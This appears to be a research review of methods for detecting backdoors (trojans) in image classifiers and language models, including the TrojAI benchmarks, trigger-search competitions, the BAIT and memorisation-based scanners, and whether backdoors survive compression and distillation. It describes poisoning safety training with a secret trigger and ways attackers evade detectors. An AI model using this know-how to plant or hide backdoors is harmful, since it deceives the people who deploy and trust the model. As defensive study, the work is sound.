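NIST researchers tried to measure unused capacity directly. A layer of 8 units has 2^8 = 256 possible patterns of active and inactive units, and they counted how many of these a network uses and how evenly. They expected a trojaned network to use more patterns. In toy networks that separate orange dots from blue ones, making the trojan 2.25 times larger changed the measure by a factor of 2.24 for one colour and 2.37 for the other. But the smallest difference between a clean and a trojaned network was about 0.45, and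 retraining a network from a new random start typically changed the measure by up to 0.46. With dots in a more complicated spiral, the difference fell to about 0.03.

They then compared one clean and three trojaned traffic-sign networks from TrojAI's fourth round. Some values of the measure appeared only in the trojaned networks, but this could be chance because there was only one clean network. A colour filter used as a trigger reduced the number of patterns in the early layers because it made the images more alike. The effect of a trojan on capacity may therefore depend on the trigger, and measuring the colour filter's effect required images that already had the filter applied.

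Huster and colleagues suggest, as an untested defence, that developers use networks no larger than the task needs. Their conjecture is about a network's capacity when it learns the trojan, so it doesn't imply that compressing a finished network would expose the trojan. Pruning removes weights after the trojan has been learned, and quantization doesn't reduce the number of weights. A small student network trained by distillation is closer to the case they describe, provided that the student learns the trojan from its teacher.

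### What a fair test would hold out

A test of general skill has to include networks that differ from the training examples in a known way, not just a varied set of networks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) used 288 networks with many trigger patterns, sizes, positions and poisoning rates, but drew all of these from one predefined range and removed networks whose trojans did not work well. A high score on these networks would show that a detector can handle variation within that range, but not whether it can recognise a trojan from outside it.

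Researchers could hold out the type of trigger by training a detector on networks with patch triggers and testing it on networks with colour-filter triggers. They could hold out the architecture just as easily. Both tests should keep everything else the same, because round 13 changed several things at once, which made the cause of the failures unclear.

The training recipe is harder to hold out because it includes choices that nobody thought to record. Ideally, a second research team would make the test networks with its own software and settings. It would also need to train the clean networks for as long as the trojaned ones and show them the same images containing the trigger, but with correct labels. If a detector could still tell clean networks from trojaned ones, its success could not be due to training length or exposure to the trigger.

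The researchers would also have to fix the detector's settings and cut-off before seeing the new networks, and report false alarms as well as the AUROC. After testing each change separately, they could combine all three, which is closer to what a buyer faces. TrojAI's comparison across rounds came closest to this because both the triggers and the training methods changed, but the same evaluators built all the networks.

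## How does testing change for language models?

A detector for a traffic-sign classifier can try all 43 classes as possible targets, and one for a sentiment classifier has only two to try. A large language model writes text of any length, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker can choose any text as the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed K-Arm, gives the example of a model that recommends a candidate with the words "Micheal! He is the best". That target is seven tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, possible targets of the same length.

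As with smaller text models, words can't change gradually, so a new word suggested by a gradient may not help. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target. One wrong token can change the rest of the reply.

Shen and colleagues trojaned a 7-billion-parameter model, using "Thunder rolls across the sky" as the trigger. They adapted four search methods, including the text method DBS, to look for the trigger and the target together. Over 1,000 steps, the error kept rising and falling, and no method found the trigger or the target.

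### TrojAI's three language-model rounds

Language models also take a lot of computing power to train and a lot of space to store. The 24 models in llm-pretrain-apr2024, TrojAI's first round of large language models, average 12.7 GB each.

| Round | Training models | Test models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| llm-instruct-oct2024 | 11 | 136 | 147 |
| mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024 (removing trojans) | 2 | 21 | 23 |

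None of these rounds had a holdout set. For the first round, NIST trained 209 models but kept few. To be kept, a trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 0.25, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95 percent of the time.

Reese and colleagues report that four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the 12 test models. Twelve models are too few to estimate how often a detector fails. If six of them had trojans, a detector that normally misses a quarter of trojans would still catch all six almost one time in five.

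The trojans in this round were also easy to find, because the models reproduced the triggers and replies when given only the first part. The evaluators had trained each trojaned model on text in which a fixed trigger phrase led to a fixed reply. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Those three words rarely occur together in ordinary writing, but they appeared together many times in the text used to implant the trojan. When given only the word "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer". Similarly, when given the first token of a fixed reply, it produced the rest.

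A language model can output its own trigger, which a classifier can't do because it outputs only labels. A detector can therefore feed the language model one starting word after another and look for continuations that the model gives far too high a probability. The detector doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or how the two are connected.

In the later rounds, the trigger changed the content of the model's answer instead of producing a fixed reply. The evaluators used an open Llama model to write a second, trojaned answer to each question in a public instruction dataset, then trained their models to give that answer when the trigger was present. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to it. The trojaned model also wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, so it had learned a kind of behaviour rather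 than a particular text.

A detector that looks for one suspiciously certain reply would find nothing in such a model. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so the model might reveal it. The attack success rate is also harder to measure, because counting exact copies of a target sentence no longer works. A person or another model has to judge whether each reply contains an advertisement.

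### Recognising an active trojan from inside the model

Reese and colleagues also describe a study of whether a model's internal activations show that a trojan is active. The researchers took the first 40 of the 209 models, including some that had not qualified for the round, and trained a linear probe for every trojan at every layer. A linear probe is a very simple classifier. If h is the list of activations at the last token of a prompt, the probe calculates

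d = (mean of h when the trojan is active) − (mean of h when it is not)

score = d · h

and a high score means that the trojan is probably active. The prompts came from a public collection of questions. Half contained the trigger, and in one version of the experiment the other half contained only its last word, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising that word.

Using the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators had implanted the trojan. The mean was 0.998 when the target text had directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. Trojans with a higher attack success rate seemed easier to detect overall, but the relationship was weakly negative within the second group,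 so the placement of the target text probably explains most of the overall trend.

These figures measure how well the probe ranks prompts given to a single model, so they are not comparable with the AUROCs of TrojAI's detectors, which rank whole models. The researchers also needed the trigger to train the probe, and a buyer who knew the trigger would already know that the model had a trojan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites other experiments in which probes trained on generic pairs of statements, without the trigger, had AUROCs above 0.99. Such a probe could help monitor a model in service, but like the STRIP filter for images, it can't detect the trojan until somebody uses the trigger.

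### The 2023 challenge: working triggers, but not the planted ones

The second Trojan Detection Challenge, held from July to November 2023, used language models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the detection model with 1.4 billion parameters and 121 for the one with 6.9 billion. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. For example, the harmless sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." produced a command that alters system files.

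Competitors received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They also had the original model from before the trojans were added. The organisers scored two things:

recall = average, over all planted triggers, of the similarity to the closest submitted trigger

REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate) = average similarity between the text that a submitted trigger produces and the target text

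Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compared several search methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (organisers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (organisers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (organisers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
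| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adapts gradient search to discrete text. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, tries a random selection of them on the model, and keeps the one that works best. The winning team changed the objective to focus on the least likely token of the target, since one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. Together with better settings, this raised the REASR from 0.068 to 0.987. A low score for a published search method may therefore depend more on how the method was set up than on how well the trojan is hidden.

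The recall score of 0.167 is no better than guessing, because random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 from accidental word matches. The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no team identified the planted triggers, although the best teams could produce almost every target text.

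One reason they found is that a search started at a planted trigger in the smaller model stayed there only about 33 percent of the time. Otherwise, it moved to a nearby text that produced the target more reliably, so a search for the most effective trigger will usually miss the planted one. The organisers had already trained the final models to make searches harder, and in an earlier version the search stayed at the planted trigger only 5.5 percent of the time.

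As with images, a trigger found by this kind of search is weak evidence of a trojan, because the search can also make untrojaned language models produce chosen text. Small numerical differences can also stop such triggers from working. Straznickas and colleagues' triggers all worked on their own computers, but a few failed on the organisers' computers because a different batch size slightly changed the results of 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding to 4 bits is a far larger change.

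Competitors didn't have to determine whether a model had a trojan, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably a much easier task. A real buyer wouldn't have the list of targets or the example triggers, and might not have the original model.

### Five poisoned chat models

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference used triggers that switch off a chat model's safety training. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) explain in *Competition Report* that this training relies on people who compare a model's answers and mark the better one. An attacker among them can add a secret word to harmful questions and mark the harmful answer as better. The model then refuses harmful questions unless they contain the word.

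The organisers made five models this way from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. A quarter of the training data carried the trigger, far more than a lone attacker could normally contribute. For each model, competitors had to find a text of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model rated the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones, and the organisers added up the average ratings for the five models.

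The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of 12 entries reached −33.4, achieving 91 percent of that drop. The second reached −29.7 and the third −20.4. The second entry found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger, the winner found a text that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

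The two best entries compared the models with one another. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. All five models came from the same original, so a token whose embedding had changed unusually in one of them might be part of a trigger. The winning team cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for each of four models. The runner-up's method picked out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" in one model, and the entrant guessed the missing parts of "GlobalWarmingIsReal", helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English.

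Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers. The third-placed entry did not compare embeddings, so its much lower score is probably a better guide to what a defender could achieve. All five models had trojans, so the competition could not measure false alarms.

### Scanners that exploit memorised text

TrojAI's final report concludes that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make "traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. The evidence supports this for methods that search directly for a trigger. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing methods to language models, and these methods averaged an AUROC of 0.61. But their own scanner, BAIT, reached 0.98 on the same kinds of attack and was one of four detectors with a perfect score in TrojAI's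 first language-model round.

BAIT searches for the target and ignores the trigger. It relies on the leak that TrojAI's evaluators noticed, in which the first token of a memorised reply brings out the rest. The scanner takes about 20 ordinary prompts, adds the same candidate token a₁ to the end of each, and calculates the average probability of every possible next token v:

q(v) = (1/n) · [P(v | prompt 1, a₁) + … + P(v | prompt n, a₁)]

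Suppose the candidate first token is "Click". A clean model might continue with "to explore the natural wonders" after a question about national parks and "for a fun and simple meal idea" after one about cooking, so no continuation has a high average probability across prompts. A trojaned model whose target begins with "Click" tends to continue with the same malicious link whatever the prompt. BAIT extends the most consistent continuations token by token, drops those whose next token becomes uncertain, and reports a trojan if a whole sequence remains highly probable across the prompts.

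Trying every first token on 20 prompts takes 640,000 predictions, which is a lot of computing but far less than 10^31 predictions would take. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also scan models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, three of them closed. BAIT is designed mainly for trojans that always give the same reply, a weakness that TrojAI's evaluators removed when they switched to advertisements.

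Microsoft's February 2026 scanner finds the trigger itself by using training data that the model leaks. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that trojaned models memorise the examples containing the trigger especially well. When they gave a trojaned chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often reproduced a complete training example, with the trigger, the question and the target reply.

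The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It then collects the character strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, as if the model were processing it separately. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token matters.
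- The model becomes much more certain of its next word. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p. Eight equally likely words give 3 bits, while one word at 99 percent and another at 1 percent give about 0.08.
- The reply differs greatly from the one without the candidate.

Reese and colleagues found that the trigger in one of the SaTML models received much more attention than other words. This seems to contradict the first sign, but the trigger came at the end of the prompt in that test, so only the words of the reply could attend to it. Both results fit a model in which the reply depends on the trigger but the rest of the prompt hardly interacts with it.

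The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of a longer trigger set off the trojan about half the time, though other models were less tolerant of inexact triggers. An attacker can reduce this tolerance, for example by training the model to ignore near matches.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models whose trigger produces a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the real false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of six models trained to write insecure code, whose replies vary. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, somewhat more than TrojAI's largest, but the results do not show how well the method works on the much larger models that leading companies sell. Microsoft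 warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models, and that it needs access to the weights.

TrojAI's judgement is therefore too broad. The scanners can detect trojans with fixed wording in models of moderate size because they avoid the search that TrojAI judged infeasible. However, they depend on the model having memorised something, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent that memorisation.

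*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers without running the model. It calculates a statistic from the early layers of a fine-tuned model and uses it to rank the whole vocabulary. When the attacker had left those layers unchanged, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker had retrained them on clean data to cover the traces, it did in 10 of 12. But when the attacker added the statistic to the training as a penalty, the method failed on both models at every penalty strength, while the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it, at least until attackers adapted again.

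### Triggers without fixed wording

The meaning of a prompt can also trigger a trojan in a language model. The trigger might be any sign that the year is 2028, or any question about a certain person. No word or phrase appears in every such prompt, so a scanner has no fixed string to extract.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 models trained to give biased answers on particular tasks, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them because it searches for a trigger, although the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content. On a public model with an explicit trigger, it ranked the correct phrase first and extracted it with 288 of the 510 settings, so the failure on the 18 models reflects the kind of attack and not a faulty installation. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented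 Scanning* (2026) likewise states that trigger inversion cannot apply where the harmful behaviour needs no explicit trigger.

Leaks may also be rarer when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trojan responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the trojan. This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's full scan, so it tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself. The study's own method scores ordinary texts to find those that are close to the trigger. It found a prompt about Harry Potter that lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the trojan but would have helped an investigator identify the trigger.

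A defender who knows what a trojaned model will do may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the target behaviour, and looked for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce it. They then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on simple, purpose-built trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

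### Larger collections

Comparing such methods fairly requires many more models than TrojAI could supply. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard procedure for implanting trojans in language models and measuring how well attacks and defences work across architectures and datasets. Like BackdoorBench for images, it is mainly a toolkit that lets researchers make trojaned models under the same conditions, but it doesn't replace a sealed test in which someone else chooses the trojans.

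*ToxScreen* (2026) is closer to TrojAI's collections but much larger. It has about 800 trojaned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 194 models in TrojAI's three language-model rounds. Its trojans are designed to stop a model refusing harmful requests, change the sentiment of its answers, make it misjudge whether content is safe, or steer what it writes about particular people or organisations. The type of trigger and the share of training examples that contain it also vary, so researchers can check whether a scanner works only when the trigger is a fixed phrase that appears in many of the training examples.

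Some of the models changed in unintended ways. Several scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and some became easier to jailbreak even without the trigger. A detector could pick up these side effects without finding the trojan, but *ToxScreen* gives credit only for recovering the planted trigger. The winners of the 2023 challenge would have scored close to zero by that standard.

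## Does a trigger survive compression, and can detectors still find it?

Whether a trigger still works after compression and whether a detector can still find it are separate questions.

In December 2025, Pandey and Ye tested whether a trigger survives compression and whether detectors can still find it. They trained two networks of a common type, ResNet-18, with the white-square trojan from the traffic-sign example. One network sorts traffic signs into 43 kinds, and the other sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They made an 8-bit and a 4-bit version of each network and ran five defences on the originals and the compressed versions.

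### One trojan at three levels of precision

| Network | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Defences that found the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | 1 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | 1 of 5 |

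The trigger kept working in every version. At 4 bits, the traffic-sign network lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of attack success rate (ASR).

The 4-bit CIFAR-10 network misclassifies almost half of ordinary photographs, so it is too inaccurate to use, but its high ASR is still mostly due to the trigger. The test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each class, and the network misclassified 4,730 of them without the trigger. Even if it had put all of those errors in the target class and recognised every photograph that belonged there, it would have assigned only 57 percent of the photographs to that class. With the trigger square added, it assigned 91 percent.

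Detection went much worse. Of ten attempts at each precision, two succeeded at 32 bits, none at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization "neutralizes all evaluated defenses".

However, Neural Cleanse made all three detections, and the other four defences had little chance even at full precision. Activation Clustering and a related method, Spectral Signatures, are meant to find poisoned examples among the training images, but Pandey and Ye gave every defence only clean images. STRIP detects images that carry a trigger, and none of these did. Pandey and Ye set its threshold so that 5 percent of clean images would fall below it, and raised an alarm if more than 5 percent of the tested images did. They turned the fifth defence, Fine-Pruning, from a method for repairing networks into a detector by flagging any network in which more than 0.1 percent of the neurons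 hardly respond to clean images. They suggest that better settings might have helped these defences, but no setting could replace the missing poisoned images.

The experiment in effect tests Neural Cleanse on two trojaned networks. It included no clean networks, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Even at 32 bits, detection on CIFAR-10 was not clear-cut. The recovered trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 for all classes. For the anomaly index to exceed 2, the median absolute deviation had to be below 66.5 / (2 × 1.4826), or about 22. A modest change in the other classes' trigger sizes could have reversed the result.

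### Why the 8-bit scan probably failed

In the 8-bit networks, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger of the same size, 27.9, for every class, so no class stood out. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions and sudden jumps that make a gradient search fail. But the search changes the image, not the weights, and a network with rounded weights can still respond smoothly to small changes in the image. Neural Cleanse also still found the trojan in one of the 4-bit networks, whose weights were much coarser.

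A simpler explanation may be that the convolution layers, which slide small filters across a picture, were never converted to 8-bit. Pandey and Ye made the 8-bit versions with the "dynamic quantization" function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to PyTorch's *Quantization* page, this function converts linear layers but not convolution layers. In the PyTorch forum thread *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, the user babak_hss explicitly asked the function to convert one layer of each kind, and only the linear layer changed.

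ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolution layers. Its only linear layer is the last one, which for ten classes holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. The "8-bit" CIFAR-10 network was therefore probably a 32-bit network with 0.05 percent of its weights rounded. This would explain why its clean accuracy and ASR matched the original's to a tenth of a point.

PyTorch's quantized layers also support only the forward pass, so the program can calculate the network's output but not its gradients. Neural Cleanse needs gradients to move the output towards the chosen class, and these must pass back through the last layer, the only layer that blocks them. Only the penalty on the mask's size would then guide the search. That penalty is the same for every class, so searches from the same starting point would all end at the same size. The program might not report an error, because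 the penalty still has a gradient.

The size of 27.9 also fits this explanation. The 8-bit and 32-bit networks classify images almost identically, so a pattern that small should have worked in both if it worked at all. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, the search needed a pattern of size 215.6 even for the target class, which should be the easiest.

This explanation is an inference from the documentation, which describes a slightly later version of PyTorch than the one Pandey and Ye used. To check it, someone could round all the weights to 8 bits, convert them back to 32-bit numbers and repeat the search, as Pandey and Ye did with the 4-bit versions. If the explanation is right, the 8-bit failure provides almost no evidence about whether compression hides a trojan.

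The evidence that the trojan survives 8-bit rounding is weaker too, because so few weights changed. But the traffic-sign trojan survived 4-bit rounding of every layer, which uses steps about 18 times as wide, so it would very probably survive 8-bit rounding of the whole network. That 4-bit network is also the only one that Pandey and Ye fully compressed without ruining it, and Neural Cleanse detected its trojan.

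### Other evidence on quantized networks

Other detectors have failed on 8-bit networks for practical reasons. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) tested four defences on dormant trojans that 8-bit rounding had activated. The researchers chose a white square as the trigger because it is easy to detect, but ABS and MNTD both missed it. The researchers think this is mainly because both detectors were designed for 32-bit networks. MNTD, for example, classifies a network by its output values, which in the 8-bit networks were whole numbers from −128 to 127 instead of finely graded ones. Training MNTD on the outputs of 8-bit networks might fix this. According to Pandey and Ye, Hua Ma and colleagues also found in 2024 that four defences worked less well on quantized networks.

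There is a mathematical reason to expect a strong trigger to survive mild compression. A network gives every class a score and chooses the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that compression can change the network's answer for an image only if

margin ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and L is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change.

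They calculated both sides for one image, using a ResNet-18 they had trained to misbehave once pruned. The margin was 2.55. Pruning 10 percent of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, below the margin, so the answer could not change. At 11 percent the right-hand side was 5.40, which allows a change, but the answer did not change until 17 percent. They estimated L from the network's behaviour near its current weights, so the 10 percent limit is approximate and not strictly guaranteed.

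The same inequality applies to an image with a trigger. A trigger that works 99 percent of the time probably produces wide margins on most images, so compression mild enough to leave ordinary images correctly classified would usually leave the trigger working too.

Evans and Tanner's experiments with ordinary trojans fit this expectation. They reduced the last layer of three CIFAR-10 classifiers from rank 10 to rank 8 using low-rank approximation, which replaces a table of weights with one that takes fewer numbers to describe. The trojans kept an ASR of 97.0 to 98.6 percent. They also pruned 20 percent of the weights in Phi-2, a small language model. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0 to 88.5 percent, but the trigger still worked every time. These results probably overstate how well an ordinary trojan survives, because Evans and Tanner also trained the compressed versions to respond to the trigger.

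For models that process both images and text, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that quantization either left the trojan working or ruined the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

### Pruning to remove a trojan, and to detect one

Pruning a network to save memory is different from pruning it to remove a trojan. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that respond least to them, then briefly retrains the rest. The method relies on neurons reserved for the trigger staying inactive on clean images. Removing the smallest weights instead could easily miss these neurons, since a neuron that overrides the rest of the image may well have large weights.

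If a trojan survives in a network pruned for size, that is therefore not evidence against Fine-Pruning. Fine-Pruning's success also wouldn't show that ordinary pruning makes a network safe, especially since retraining may account for much of that success. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure the ASR after pruning and again after retraining. Pandey and Ye's results don't help here, because they counted inactive neurons without removing any.

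Among later repair methods, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, while Neural Attention Distillation retrains the suspect network using a teacher network. TrojAI's rounds on removing trojans had mixed results. Reese and colleagues conclude that such methods can reduce the threat, but that removing trojans completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. A defender still can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

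Pruning can also help to detect a trojan. At NIST, Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, tried this on the 2,104 training models of TrojAI's first two rounds. Their program makes several pruned copies of a network, usually by ranking the filters in each layer by size and removing a different group from each copy. It then measures each copy's accuracy on clean images and combines the results:

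score = b₀ + b₁ · A₁ + b₂ · A₂ + … + bₖ · Aₖ

A₁ to Aₖ are the accuracies of the k copies, and the coefficients b come from labelled networks of the same architecture. The method needs no trigger or gradients. It assumes a trojan occupies some filters, so a trojaned network loses accuracy in a different pattern from a clean one as filters are removed.

The program correctly classified 69.73 percent of the first-round models and 82.41 percent of the second-round models, where guessing would get 50 percent. In the second round, it wrongly flagged clean models about as often as it missed trojaned ones. It took an average of 41 seconds per model without a graphics processor. In the first round, each additional copy reduced the error by about 0.49 percentage points, and each additional image reduced it by about 0.05.

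The second-round accuracy is probably too high. That round had about 50 models for each of 22 architectures, and the best setting for nearly every architecture used 15 pruned copies. Bajcsy and Majurski were therefore usually fitting 16 coefficients to about 50 models, after choosing the best of up to 20 settings for each architecture. They describe no separate test models, so some of the accuracy may come from chance differences. The first round's lower accuracy is more reliable because that round had 286 to 395 models per architecture.

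If trojaned networks do lose accuracy in a different pattern, an already pruned network poses a problem for this detector. The pruned network's accuracies start from a different point, so coefficients from unpruned networks may no longer apply.

### What a distilled student learns

A distilled student model has to learn the trojan from examples, so the trojan's survival depends largely on whether the trigger appears in the text or images used for distillation.

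*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six trojaned teacher models into students using Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with no planted triggers. The teachers were versions of Llama 2, an open language model, with trojans that made them comply with harmful requests. The strongest trojan worked on 93.3 percent of triggered requests in the teacher but 2.0 percent in the student. The other five worked on 10.3 to 36.7 percent in the teachers and 0.7 to 5.7 percent in the students. Students complied with up to 4.3 percent of harmful requests even without a trigger, and triggers added at most 3 percentage points.

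The words in these triggers occur in about 1 percent of Alpaca's instructions or not at all, so the students had almost no chance to see how the teacher responded to the triggers. The students probably had enough capacity to learn them, since they had 7 billion parameters. An attacker who expects distillation can build triggers from words that are common in such data. When De Muri and colleagues did this, the attack success rate (ASR) in students reached about 60 percent.

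*BackWeak* (2025) found that when an image classifier is distilled, the student acquires more of the trojan if its training relies more on the teacher's outputs and less on the true labels.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (November 2026) examined what happens when the distillation data does contain the trigger, for example because an attacker contributed some of the prompts. Their trigger was the string "tq", which was meant to produce a fixed refusal. They distilled models with 3 or 4 billion parameters into students with 0.5 or 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. In one version of the experiment, the trigger appeared at a random point in the prompt, and in the other, always at the end.

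They also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". A model that refuses after any odd string has learned something broader than the trigger. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, averaged over three training runs:

| Model family | Trigger position | Teacher: trigger | Teacher: other strings | Student: trigger | Student: other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
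| Qwen | End | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama | Random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama | End | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma | Random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |
| Gemma | End | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |

Triggers at the end of the prompt survived almost fully, while those at random positions became weaker. The ASR alone is misleading in several rows. The Qwen student in the first row refused 16.1 percent of triggered prompts, but it refused slightly more of the prompts with other strings, so it had not learned the trigger. The Llama student in the fourth row responded to the trigger much more specifically than its teacher.

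Some students learned the trojan without the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts with human-written answers, adding the fixed refusal wherever the trigger appeared. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned it from those 150 examples alone and refused 87 to 93 percent of triggered prompts. The Qwen student, the smallest, refused only about 10 percent. A trojan in a student may therefore come from the distillation data rather than the teacher, in which case checking the teacher would not reveal it.

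When the researchers removed all triggered prompts from the data, no student distinguished the trigger from the other strings, which agrees with De Muri and colleagues' results on Alpaca. For the Qwen student, 60 triggered prompts at the end position were too few to learn this distinction, and 150 were enough. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share of the data matters more.

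Distillation also changed where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt still refused 44 to 89 percent of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused 85 to 88 percent with the trigger at the end but only 10 to 14 percent with it in the middle. A tester who tried only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the trojan. Scanners such as Microsoft's, which puts its candidate triggers in front of the prompt, might also miss a student that responds only to a trigger at the end. Sumit and colleagues did not test triggers in front of the prompt.

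### Triggers that work only some of the time

The trojan partly survived in the Llama student, whose trigger worked on 47 percent of prompts. Detectors might miss such trojans, which are rare in TrojAI's main collections. Reese and colleagues describe a study of whether they do, using models that NIST had trained for two TrojAI rounds but rejected because their triggers were too unreliable.

The first was a question-answering round from August 2023. NIST scored these models by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the expected ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. To enter the round, a trojaned model needed an F1 above 0.75 on ordinary questions and also on triggered ones, where its answers were compared with the attacker's. The study selected models that scored above 0.75 on ordinary questions but below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most scored between 0.1 and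 0.4 with the trigger, and none above 0.6.

The researchers then tested how well each detector submitted up to March 2024 could distinguish the weakly trojaned models from the clean models in the original test set. The AUROC fell for most detectors, but the median fall was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not consistently lose more than the others. In this round, a weak trigger was almost as easy to detect as a strong one, perhaps because even an unsuccessful attempt to implant a trojan leaves traces in the weights.

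The results for large language models were less reassuring. From the models NIST had trained for the April 2024 round, the researchers chose 12 that still did well enough on the general-knowledge test but in which every trigger worked less than 95 percent of the time. They ran each team's best detector on these 12. The results varied widely among the four detectors that had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on the official test models, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

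Twelve models are too few to measure any one detector's performance precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. One possible cause is that some language-model detectors depend on memorised text. BAIT, for example, needs the model to continue the attacker's reply with near certainty, and a model that gives that reply only some of the time has probably memorised it less firmly.

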